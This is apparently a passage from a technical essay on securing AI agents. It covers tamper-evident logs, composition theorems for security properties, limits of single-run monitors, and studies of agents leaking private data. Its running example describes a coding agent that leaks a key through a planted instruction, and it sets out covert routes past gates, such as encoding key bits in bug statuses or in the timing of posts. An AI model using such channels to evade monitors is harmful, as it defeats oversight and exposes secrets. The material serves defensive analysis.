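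The company signs h4 and gives a copy to an outside auditor. If somebody later edits e2, the recomputed h2, h3 and h4 all change, so h4 no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting e3 also causes a mismatch. If somebody deletes e4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain ending in h3, and only someone who holds h4 can tell that an entry is missing.

A dishonest operator might also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each of two auditors. Each version would pass every check on its own. The auditors would detect this by comparing the final digests of the logs they were shown, which must match if the logs are identical.

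To confirm that e3 is in the chain, an auditor needs every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this cheaper by hashing the entries in pairs:

a = H(e1, e2), b = H(e3, e4), root = H(a, b).

To check e3, an auditor who holds the root needs only a and e4 (or e4's digest, in the usual form of the tree). With a million entries, about twenty digests are enough. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach proposed a tree-shaped log that also lets an auditor verify, with similarly few digests, that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

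Public logs make it harder to show different people different versions. As the security blog Unmitigated Risk describes, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute server software in such a log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged build. Outsiders can therefore examine the same software that handles users' data.

### Events that never reach the log

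All these checks test whether anyone has changed the log's entries since they were recorded (integrity), not whether every relevant event has an entry (completeness). If Friday's agent had also sent the key through a command that bypasses the logging point, the log would still have four entries, h4 would still match, and no calculation on those entries could reveal the fifth event.

The chain also cannot reveal that an authorised writer made a false entry. If the logging program records that a developer named Dana approved the report when she did not, the chain preserves that entry just as it would a true one.

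Logs can also be incomplete for more ordinary reasons. In the log that Oswal and Cadeddu built, a customer can export the records for some period and verify them with an independent tool. They found that a partial export could pass for the whole record. They now require each export to state the period it covers, and to count as incomplete whenever the system cannot determine whether it is complete. The log also cannot include agents that never contact the control system. To find them, Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing several sources, such as program code, running software and issued credentials. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no known code deserves attention.

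The general remedy is a second record, kept independently so that it is unlikely to contain the same errors. If the tracking service keeps its own list of the reports it received, the company can compare that list with the log. A report that appears only on the service's list suggests that the log is missing an entry. The comparison covers only that service, so it would not reveal a copy of the key sent somewhere else.

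### From an entry to an authorised delivery

An entry such as "report posted, 16:02" is not enough for traceability. The record needs at least five pieces of information, and if any of them is missing, it can look innocent even though something else happened.

| Item | What could have happened if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Principal: the named person who approved | Any of the dozen developers who share the account gave the approval |
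| Request: task, destination and a number used once | Somebody reused the approval of last week's report |
| Payload digest: the hash of the exact text | Somebody changed the text after the approval |
| Software measurement: attested hashes of the agent's software and model | Another program sent the report with the agent's credential |
| Observed effect: a signed receipt from the tracking service | The agent tried to post the report, but it never arrived |

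The log must link all five to the same request. Otherwise, somebody can match Dana's approval of one report with the receipt for another, much as a relay attack joins one machine's evidence to another's connection. The company can prevent this by repeating the request number and payload digest in every entry. Dana signs the number, the digest and the destination. The gate hashes the outgoing text and refuses it if the digest differs from the one she signed. It also adds the software measurement, which must come from the machine that sent the text. The tracking service signs a receipt with the same number and the digest of what it received. An investigator can then check that all the digests agree.

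Oswal and Cadeddu's design suggests a sixth item, the version of the rules. Their customers can redefine what an action such as "publish report" includes, so each record refers to the definition in force at the time.

Part of this chain already has a formal proof in another setting. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) presents Hacher, a system that runs short programs in protected hardware, and uses the protocol prover Tamarin to show that an attested result comes from the correct program and validated inputs. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and the user and the program's supplier exchange one of the keys over a secure channel.

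The scheduled Friday job could not easily produce such a record, because Dana cannot sign the digest of a report before the agent has written it. She would have to approve each report afterward. Even then, she might see a line of random-looking letters at the bottom and sign anyway. Her signature would prove that she approved those exact bytes, but not that she knew they contained the key.

### What researchers have tested

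Several recent agent systems include tamper-evident records, but their published results mostly concern other parts of the systems. Oswal and Cadeddu's log is running in private pilots, but they base their argument for it on its design and on standard cryptographic assumptions.

AEGIS, the monitoring system by Li and colleagues, writes all its decisions to a tamper-evident ledger. Its main results concern detection and speed. In a controlled test, its task limits alone caught 75 per cent of the attacks, and adding patterns of known attacks raised this to 100 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the ledger is complete.

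Qin and colleagues record the actions that their gate permits in a signed chain. They tested the gate with 32 attempts to get forbidden actions past it. A filter that checked names and stated intentions let through 75 per cent of them, while the strongest version, which tracks what an action does as it runs, let through none. This is good evidence that the gate works, at least against these 32 attempts, but the test did not measure how often an agent's log misses an event or contains a false entry. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the log with records kept outside the system, such as receipts from the receiving service.

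## Which security properties survive when components are joined

If the company has verified each of its controls separately, what it can conclude about the joined system depends on the kind of property it wants. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s and have proved that some properties always survive joining, while others, such as secrecy, survive only under extra conditions.

### Guarantees that need no assumptions

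A safety property forbids some unwanted event, and any trace that violates it does so after finitely many steps. An example is "The gate never approves an address that is not on its list." If the gate keeps this property whatever other components send it, connecting it to them cannot break the property.

This follows from how theorists define joining. A sequence of events is a trace of the joined system only if the gate's events in it, taken alone, form a trace that the gate could produce by itself, and the same is true for every other component. If no trace of the gate contains a forbidden approval, no trace of the joined system does either. The same argument applies to the log, so the joined system keeps both properties, and it would keep any number of properties of this kind.

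### Guarantees that depend on each other

Most guarantees come with assumptions about other components, as the gate's does about the identity check. Abadi and Lamport (1990), in *Composing Specifications*, gave a rule for such cases. Each component i has a guarantee Mi and an assumption Ei about its surroundings. The system as a whole should have property M if the outside world satisfies assumption E. The rule has three conditions:

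1. If every component keeps its guarantee Mi, the system has property M.
2. If every component keeps its guarantee and the outside world satisfies E, then every assumption Ei is true.
3. Each component keeps its guarantee Mi as long as its assumption Ei is true.

If all three conditions hold, the rule implies that the system has property M whenever E is true. The company's controls fail the first condition, because all five guarantees held on Friday and the key still leaked.

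Even when all three conditions hold, the conclusion can be false. Abadi and Lamport pointed out that the reasoning is circular, because the second condition derives the assumptions from the guarantees and the third derives the guarantees from the assumptions. For example, a gate may release a report once the log has recorded it, while the log records a report once the gate has released it. Each meets its guarantee if the other does, but when the company connects them, both wait forever and no report leaves.

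"Every report eventually leaves" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must happen at some point. For safety properties, induction over time can break the circle. Suppose the company splits the reporting job between a drafter, which writes text, and an editor, which sends back corrections. Neither has the key at the start, but each reuses text that it receives from the other. Let D stand for "the drafter never sends the key" and R for "the editor never sends the key". The simplest version of the rule, which *A Logical View of Composition* describes as unsound in general, would be:

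If R implies D, and D implies R, then D and R are both true.

This reasoning is invalid because both implications also hold when D and R are both false. The two programs could start sending each other the key at the same moment without violating either implication.

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport dealt with a related weakness. If the drafter's specification is only "R implies D", the drafter may leak the key on Monday and still meet its specification if the editor leaks it on Tuesday, because R is then false. They therefore required something stronger, that the guarantee stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. The argument for the drafter and the editor now works:

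- At step 0, neither program has sent the key.
- Suppose neither has sent it up to step n. The drafter's assumption has held up to step n, so its guarantee holds up to step n + 1. The same is true of the editor.
- So neither program ever sends the key.

There cannot be a first leak. This argument works only if the system starts with no leaks and the property is a safety property, because only a violation that happens at a definite moment can have a first occurrence.

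The assumptions can be much simpler than a full description of the other component. In an example from *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, two processes share the numbers a and b. The proof for one of them needs to assume only that b does not change while a is greater than b. A proof can also fail when the system is correct. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) showed that several circular rules, though sound, cannot derive every true property of a joined system, and it offered a rule that can.

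### Secrecy as noninterference

The usual formal definition of secrecy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. Let α be a sequence of inputs, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the secret ones. The system is secure if, for every α and every action a by a public observer,

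output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α)), a).

For the coding agent, the secret input is the key and the public observer is the tracking service. The system is secure if the service would receive the same report from an agent that had never read the key. Friday's report fails this test because of its last line.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition works only for deterministic systems, in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Many real systems are nondeterministic, for instance because several programs run at once and their order varies. Two later definitions cover such systems. Sutherland's deducibility security (1986) requires every public observation to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs. McCullough's generalised noninterference requires that, if secret inputs are inserted into or deleted from any trace, the result can be made into a valid trace by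 changing only secret outputs, so the public events stay the same.

Abadi and Lamport's rule does not cover these definitions. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains that they depend on what else the system could have done, so they are not properties of single traces. Properties of this kind are called hyperproperties.

### Two secure systems that leak when joined

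McCullough was the first to show that secrecy of this kind can fail when secure systems are joined. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force, gives an especially simple example using deducibility security.

System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it sends the public signal "stop", and it then publicly reports whether the number of secret messages before "stop", counting both received and sent, was odd or even. It may send secret messages and "stop" at any time. Four of its possible traces are:

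- stop, even
- secret message out, stop, odd
- secret message in, stop, odd
- secret message in, secret message out, stop, even

Someone who sees only A's public events learns nothing about the secret inputs, because "odd" might mean that a secret message came in or that A sent one itself. System B is the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. Each system is secure on its own.

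When A and B are connected, each sends all its secret messages to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both can still receive secret inputs from outside. If m messages pass between the systems, x secret inputs reach A from outside and y reach B, then A counts m + x and B counts m + y.

| Messages between A and B (m) | Outside inputs to A (x) | Outside inputs to B (y) | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
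| 0 | 0 | 0 | even | even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | odd | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | even | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | odd | odd |

The reports differ exactly when x + y is odd. An observer who sees one system report "odd" and the other "even" therefore knows that at least one secret input came from outside. On its own, A could hide an input by sending one extra message, but in the joined system that message also changes B's count, so the difference between the two counts stays the same.

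This reveals only one bit, but Brackin and colleagues warn that it is easy to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. McLean calculated the rate of the leak in another of McCullough's examples. In this example, two systems pass secret messages back and forth until a "cancel" signal arrives. Each may then publicly report "nothing to cancel" if it has no message waiting. McLean assumed that each system works too fast for an attacker to keep it busy. On its own, each would then make this report half the time, whatever the attacker did, so it would leak nothing.

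When the systems are joined, an attacker's message keeps circulating between them, so one of the two always has it. Both systems report "nothing to cancel" a quarter of the time when there is no secret input, but never when there is. McLean put the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per signal, though each system alone had a capacity of zero. At that rate, an attacker with an efficient code would need roughly 1,500 signals to send a 256-bit key.

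### Properties that survive, and their price

In the parity example, B's response to "stop" can change if a secret message arrives just before it. McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness, which he presented in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). Call two states of a system equivalent if they differ only in secret information. A restrictive system meets three requirements:

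- It accepts every input in every state, a condition called input totality. If it could refuse an input, the refusal would itself reveal something about its state.
- Equivalent states remain equivalent after inputs that differ only in their secret part.
- Whatever one state can output, an equivalent state can match with outputs that look the same to the public, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

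Restrictiveness survives any way of connecting the systems. Suppose two joined systems, A and B, have copies whose states differ from theirs only in secret information. Whatever A sends, its copy can send something that looks the same to the public. B and its copy then receive inputs that differ only in their secret part, so they remain equivalent too. The same argument applies at each step, so the public never sees a difference.

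McLean compared several properties under three kinds of connection. Systems can run side by side without communicating, form a chain in which one feeds the next, or form a loop in which the second also feeds the first.

| Property | What it requires | Side by side | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret history can occur with any possible public history | Survives | Survives | Survives |
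| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a trace leaves a possible trace | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Generalised noninterference | After a change of secret inputs, changing secret outputs can restore a valid trace | Survives | Survives | May fail |
| Restrictiveness | Secret inputs never change the public part of the state | Survives | Survives | Survives |

McLean blamed feedback for the failure. Secrecy properties of this kind require that if two traces are possible, a certain mixture of them is possible too. In a chain, the second system only has to accept what the first sends. In a loop, its reply must also be consistent with what the first system does next, and the same applies at every later step, so the required mixture may not exist.

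McLean's theory does not need input totality, but it assumes that each system can accept what the other sends. Separability does not let public events influence secret ones, so a system that satisfies it could not record public events in an audit file and send that file on a secret channel. In *A General Theory of Security Properties*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) proposed what they called the perfect security property, which lets public events affect secret outputs but prevents observers from deducing anything about secret activity. It also survives any connection, provided that the systems are input-total. Mistakes about which properties survive are easy to make, and Zakinthinos and Lee noted that McLean had wrongly listed one weaker property as surviving a chain.

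Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when there is no feedback. They then showed, in *How and why feedback composition fails* (1996), that generalised noninterference can fail only where two components form a loop with each other, so it survives if every loop has at least three components. For shorter loops, they proposed adding a component that delays each reply until after the next public event.

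*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) explains most of these results with a single lemma. When a secret event is added to or removed from one component's trace, that component may need to change some of its other events so that the public sees no difference. These corrections can disturb connected components. Mantel sorted the known results into three groups, according to whether corrections in one component never affect the other, affect it in one direction only, or affect it in both directions. The last group needs the strictest conditions, since every correction may require another.

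Mantel used this lemma to find a property that holds however components are connected. It is weaker than restrictiveness and therefore easier to verify. He did not need to assume input totality in general. His theory leaves out probabilities, so it covers only whether an event is possible.

The problem also affects working software tools such as JSFlow, Jif and SPARK Examiner, which enforce a weaker form of noninterference. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two programs can both satisfy this weaker form and still be insecure when they run in parallel. Researchers are now extending assumptions and guarantees to secrecy. Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2025), for example, developed contracts for hyperproperties and applied them to two examples from the car industry.

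### How far the theorems reach AI agents

This work has barely begun for AI agents. *CONTINUITY* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chris Zheng and Geng Yang of the company ZAST.AI challenged the assumption that combining sound controls makes an agent secure. The theorems support their doubt, but they are difficult to apply to an agent for several reasons.

Randomness is the most serious obstacle to applying generalised noninterference to AI agents. A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution that gives every word at least a tiny chance, unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones. Almost any report is therefore possible, whatever the key is. Suppose the agent posts the real key in 99 runs out of 100 and a random string of the same length in the other. An observer could not rule out any key, so the agent could satisfy generalised noninterference while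 leaking the key in nearly every run. A useful definition for agents would have to compare probabilities. Mantel mentions one composition result of that kind, but it applies only to systems whose components run in step.

Agents also depend on feedback between the model and the harness. These two components form a loop, the arrangement in which Zakinthinos and Lee found the failures. This does not mean that every agent leaks this way, but the theorems for chains do not apply to the loop.

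The missing specification is also a problem. Abadi and Lamport's third condition requires a proof that each component keeps its guarantee, and nobody can currently prove that a large language model never repeats a key. Tests can show only how often it did so on particular inputs. Even a proof about one version might not apply to the next, including when the new version only does fewer things. For instance, removing system A's freedom to send messages of its own would make it more predictable but insecure, because its public report would then reveal whether the number of secret inputs was odd or even.

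A language model easily satisfies input totality because it accepts almost any text, but this also makes prompt injection possible.

### Treating the model as arbitrary

A defender of the theorems can reply that nobody needs to prove anything about the model, because the company can apply the theorems to the software around it and assume the model itself might do anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly places the model outside the trusted computing base.

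Brackin and colleagues show that a malicious program inside a restrictive system is harmless if it can receive information only from levels at or below its security level and send only to levels at or above it. Mantel also allows unverified components if they handle only secret events or only public ones, although some properties also require them to be input-total. The company could therefore use one agent to read the whole repository, with no way to send anything out, and a second to write the status report from the public list of bugs, receiving nothing from the first. If the surrounding software enforced this separation, neither a hostile page of notes nor a badly trained model could get the key into the report.

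However, the company would lose the part of the report that depends on the code. To keep that part, it needs a component that handles both secret and public events, and under Mantel's theory somebody must verify that component. In the example, this would be a gate between the agent and the tracking service. Since the model may send the gate anything, the gate's guarantee must hold without assumptions about the model. This is again the favourable case of a safety property that holds in every environment.

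Rushby studied policies that allow secret information to reach the public only through a trusted component. His theorem can establish that no other route exists, but he calls it "a separate problem to specify what those components must do".

That problem is hard even for a very simple gate. Suppose the gate accepts only a form listing 20 bugs in a fixed order, each with one of four statuses. The form cannot contain the key as text, but each status can carry two bits. An agent that has read the key could therefore hide 40 bits of it in each report by choosing false statuses, and someone who could read the reports would have a 256-bit key after seven Fridays. The company could prevent this by taking the statuses from a program that has never had access to the key. It would also have to fix the time of each report, because an agent that chooses when to post could use the timing to send the key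 instead.

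## Policies that cannot be checked by watching one run

The gate between the coding agent and the tracking service allows or blocks each request as it arrives. Firewalls and reference monitors work the same way. Schneider called such mechanisms execution monitors and worked out which policies they can enforce in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). An execution monitor follows the steps of a single run and halts the program if its next step would break the policy. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

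### What an execution monitor can enforce

Three requirements follow from this definition:

- The policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor has no other run to compare it with.
- No later event may excuse a violation, because the program might stop before that event happens.
- Every violation must show after finitely many steps, or there would be no moment at which to halt the program.

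A policy that meets all three is a safety property, so execution monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor enforcing this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program at any attempt to send a message in the second state. Listing every way the program could send a message is the difficult part.

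Strict secrecy is not a safety property, because it depends on what the agent would have posted if the key had been different. A monitor can prevent all leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as the rule against sending, but it will also halt harmless runs, as Singh and Srinivasa found with their version of this rule. Computer scientists later proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some policies beyond safety, but these monitors also check only one run at a time.

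### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set of all its possible traces. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces. For example, "the average response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because no single slow run can show whether it holds.

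A hyperproperty is k-safety if at most k finite traces are enough to prove every violation. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. Requiring any two runs with the same public inputs to look the same to the public is 2-safety, because two such runs that look different prove a violation. For larger k, Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system may output some of the shares, but never all k across all its runs.

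Generalised noninterference, the secrecy property that can fail in feedback loops, is not a k-safety property for any k. It requires certain further traces to be possible, so proving a violation means proving that one of those traces is impossible, which no finite number of observed runs can do.

A k-safety property of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A monitor could therefore enforce the 2-safety example by running two copies with different secrets and halting them when their public outputs differ. The monitor would need enough control over the system to start the second copy.

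### The scheduling assistant

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply these ideas to agents. Their example is an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. Its user has authorised it to share when she is free or busy, but not why. Consider two possible runs:

| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for the meeting | Find a time for the meeting |
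| Free slots | The same, including 10 and 11 | The same, including 10 and 11 |
| Reason for one busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot that the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both answers are acceptable, because the offered slot is free in each run and neither message mentions an interview. But a colleague who has noticed the pattern can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

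The policy that forbids this is a condition on the set S of the assistant's possible runs. For every two runs t and t′ in S:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- low(t) is the declared purpose and the other non-sensitive inputs, such as the request.
- hi(t) is the sensitive context that the assistant may read, here the full calendar.
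- D reduces that context to what the purpose authorises, here whether each slot is free or busy.
- obs(t) is what the assistant discloses to others.
- α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. It ignores differences in wording.

So if two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must offer the same slots. Runs a and b break this rule.

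Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which receives one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this condition. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t, and imagine a system that can produce only this run.
2. The condition compares t with itself. The disclosures are identical, so the system complies.
3. An alarm on t would therefore be a false alarm for this system.
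4. The monitor receives only t, so it must react in the same way whichever system produced it. To avoid the false alarm, it has to accept t.
5. This holds for every run, so the monitor accepts all of them, including both a and b.

The proof applies however the monitor makes its decisions, whether it is a list of rules, a human reviewer or a language model of any ability.

Removing the assistant's choice is one way to avoid the problem. If a gate accepts only the earliest free slot, the authorised information fully determines the answer, and checking single runs is enough. The drawback is that the assistant cannot pick a later slot, even when one would suit the team better.

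### How much a single run can reveal

This definition of a false alarm can seem too strict. Suppose the assistant writes, "Not at nine, she has a confidential interview." Any reviewer would call that a leak. But an assistant that wrote this sentence whatever the calendar contained would comply with the formula, so an alarm would count as false. In practice, the owner would ban such sentences with a separate rule about single messages.

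Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, replaces the all-or-nothing result with a graded one. Let P0 be the probability distribution of runs without a leak and P1 that of runs with one. Their total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the leaks that a monitor blocks and the clean runs that it approves, so guessing scores 50 per cent. For any monitor that receives a single run,

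balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P0, P1).

The coding agent's leaks can fall at either end of this scale. An agent that never used a 256-bit key would almost never produce it by chance, so a report containing the key is practically proof of a leak. But if the agent hides two bits of the key in each bug's status, every report can look like one from an agent that isn't leaking the key.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors of a service that holds many customers' data. The service states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must judge whether it belongs to the customer who asked. When the right and wrong values came from the same pool, the total variation distance (TV) was 0 and all the models scored about 50 per cent, the best possible result. When the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as an address, TV was 1. A 20-line program then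 scored 100 per cent, but the models averaged only 60.9. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent in the seven models that Xu tested further. Language models can therefore perform far below the theoretical limit, and better instructions can close much of that gap.

### What current guards cover

Pandey and colleagues surveyed five research designs for guarding agents, as well as human approval of individual tool calls. They divided violations into eight classes, covering intent, purpose, the origin of data, consent and delegation.

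| Mechanism | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 | Compares runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action | 0 | No |
| Task Shield | The action and the user's task | 1 | No |
| RTBAS | Labels that follow data, and dependencies | 3 | No |
| CaMeL | Flow of data and control, capabilities | 5 | No |
| Fides | Secrecy and trust labels | 7 | No |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 | No |

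None of these systems was run. Each was credited with the most that its published design could support, so an actual implementation might do worse. All six miss the class of violations that includes the scheduling example, and the proof shows that they could catch it only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limit in its system, Fides. Labels can follow a secret that the agent copies into a message, but in the scheduling example the agent copies nothing, and the secret affects only its choice between two harmless values. Fides does not block such indirect flows, because that would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read something secret, which the paper describes as too restrictive.

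Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs one action at a time, using ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions each. Eight models approved every action in all 30 cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of the 30, but it also blocked one in 1 of 30 harmless control cases, so its blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine models blocked an obvious violation, in which an agent forwarded data to an outsider, in all 30 cases, so they were not generally lax.

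When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The second run supplied the missing information. But Pandey and colleagues do not report how the judges treated harmless pairs, so it is unclear how many false alarms paired review would cause.

### Disclosures that add up

A monitor can easily catch some violations that no single action reveals. Suppose a user allows an agent to disclose a limited amount of information from her calendar. The agent could share one permitted detail after another until the total exceeds the limit. The total depends only on what the agent has already done in this run, so the rule is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by keeping count.

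Pandey and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B as the agent, in 60 runs for each kind of guard. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure, it never did so, and that guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the user's consent, even without a guard.

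*VIGIL* (2026) provides further evidence for monitors with memory. AgentSpec and Progent, two defences that check only the pending action, missed about half the violations on a benchmark where many violations depend on earlier events. VIGIL, which checks the whole trace, caught more. On two benchmarks not designed around history-dependent violations, its lead over the next best system was 0.3 percentage points or less. It also missed steps that did not appear in the trace. In one case, an agent ran a script called "secure_archive.py", which created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file.

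Whether a monitor can stop the coding agent from leaking the key depends largely on how long the monitor keeps its records. Suppose the agent posts four characters of the key every Friday. If the monitor starts afresh each week, the leak is spread over many runs, like the shares of Clarkson and Schneider's secret. If it keeps its records all year and can recognise pieces of the key, the whole year is one trace, and the monitor can stop the leak after the first few pieces.

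Memory would not help in the scheduling example, because the run needed for comparison never happened. The slot was busy for only one reason, and no log can record what the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different.

### Whether agents leak through their choices

The theorem does not show how often agents behave like this. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with calendars that had the same free slots but different hidden reasons, and found no leak in 80 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent. This is a good result for the model, but none of the surveyed guards could have established it, and it may not hold for the next model.

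Other agents have done much worse. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models as web-browsing agents in 20 scenarios. Each agent had private information about its user and was explicitly told to protect it. In 61.1 per cent of 7,630 sessions, the agent chose the option that matched this information, even though a general option would also have completed the task. Agents chose the general option in 31.2 per cent of these sessions, compared with 87.2 per cent when they had no private information. The results show that an instruction to protect privacy is not enough, but they do not measure how common such leaks are in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to expose them.

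Paired tests can also produce false signals. Pandey and colleagues at first found a significant leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the offered slots were identical and their software had counted a word that happened to vary. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared 244 pairs of runs in which only the private data differed. At one stage of the conversations, a simple classifier distinguished the two sides of the pairs with 56.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers traced this to the way they had constructed the runs and did not count it as a leak.

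### The cost of comparing runs

A deployed monitor can get a second run by executing the request again with different hidden data. Xu measured how much this helps when the first run alone reveals nothing, and whether a language model could predict the second run without executing it.

| What the monitor has | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (the model imagines the second run) |
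| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help the models. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2 per cent of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already been given. Executing the second run helped, but the models also needed an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

Comparison requires more runs when a system is random, because two runs may differ even though the secret had no influence. A tester therefore has to compare the probabilities of the possible disclosures. Detecting a change of size ε takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², which is roughly 100 runs for each version of the hidden data if the change is 10 percentage points, and 10,000 if it is one point. Pandey and colleagues add that no finite number of runs can give certainty.

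The monitor's designer also has to decide which differences count as leaks. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that detail but only 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7 per cent of clean traffic.

### Withholding the hidden context

The theorem limits only what monitors can detect. Pandey and colleagues point out that designers can instead prevent the leak by generating each disclosure only from authorised information. If the assistant that writes to colleagues receives only a list of free and busy slots, the times it offers cannot depend on the interview.

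The idea comes from secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens proposed in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). This technique runs a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the secret run receives all the inputs, while the public run receives a default value in place of each secret input. Only the public run can produce public outputs, so secrets cannot influence them, whatever the program does. The timing of those outputs doesn't reveal secrets either, as long as the public run never has to wait for the secret one.

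Devriese and Piessens also proved, for a simple deterministic language, that a program that already kept its secrets behaves as before, as long as it finishes. A program that would have leaked its secrets still runs, but its behaviour changes without raising an alarm. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that every known method of enforcing noninterference without false alarms relied on multiple executions.

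The secret is still protected when the program is a language model, because the public run never receives it. However, behaviour is no longer guaranteed to stay unchanged, because two runs of a model can differ by chance. For example, the secret run might reserve slot 10 in the user's own calendar while the public run offers slot 11 to her colleagues.

The extra computing is usually a smaller problem than the loss of useful information. Devriese and Piessens found that running the copies in parallel saved time but used more memory, and some programs ran faster than normal. The lost information might be that the interview is likely to overrun, which would be a good reason not to offer the next slot. The user can reduce this loss by authorising disclosure of the practical consequence but not the reason. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people, includes scheduling notes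 in this form. One private note records that somebody avoids a room after a tense argument there. A sanitised note gives only the effect on scheduling, for example that meetings with a certain person should not use a certain room.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for the smallest disclosure that would still get a useful answer from a model, and found that users could withhold far more than they usually do.

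But someone or something has to decide what the agent receives. An ordinary program can turn a calendar into a list of free and busy slots. For less structured tasks, designers often use another model. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a component on the user's device that rates how sensitive each item on the screen is and how much the task needs it, then keeps the item, makes it less specific or removes it. If such a component sees the hidden reasons and they affect what it passes on, they still leak, through the component instead of the agent.

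*AirGapAgent* (2024) limits this risk with a selector that chooses which user data the agent receives before the agent talks to an outsider. Nothing the outsider says reaches the selector, so an outsider who manipulates the agent can obtain at most the selected data. The selector can leave out too much, such as lifestyle information that a doctor might need but the task description did not include. The outsider or the agent can then ask the user directly.

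The company could apply secure multi-execution to its Friday job by running two copies of the coding agent. One copy would work on the real repository but could not send anything out. The other would receive the same repository with a made-up key in the configuration file, and only this copy could post the report. If it followed the contributor's instruction to append the file, it would post the made-up key. It could still explain from the code why the release is late, unlike an agent that has only the list of bugs.

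However, the second copy could not report on tests that need the real customer database. The company would also have to prevent the first copy from leaving anything where the second could read it, including changes to the repository. Otherwise, the first copy could write the real key into a source file on Thursday and the second could post it on Friday.

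## Layered defences and shared weaknesses

Few companies can prove that a secret never influences what an agent sends, and many cannot run a second copy of every agent. Most rely on defence in depth, which places several controls between an attacker and the harm so that one can fail without disaster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this for agents because it conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.

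The coding agent's owner might add two filters, one to check the repository for planted instructions before the agent reads it and another to check each outgoing report for secrets. If each filter misses one attack in ten, multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that get past both, one in a hundred, only if the filters' misses are independent.

### When miss rates multiply

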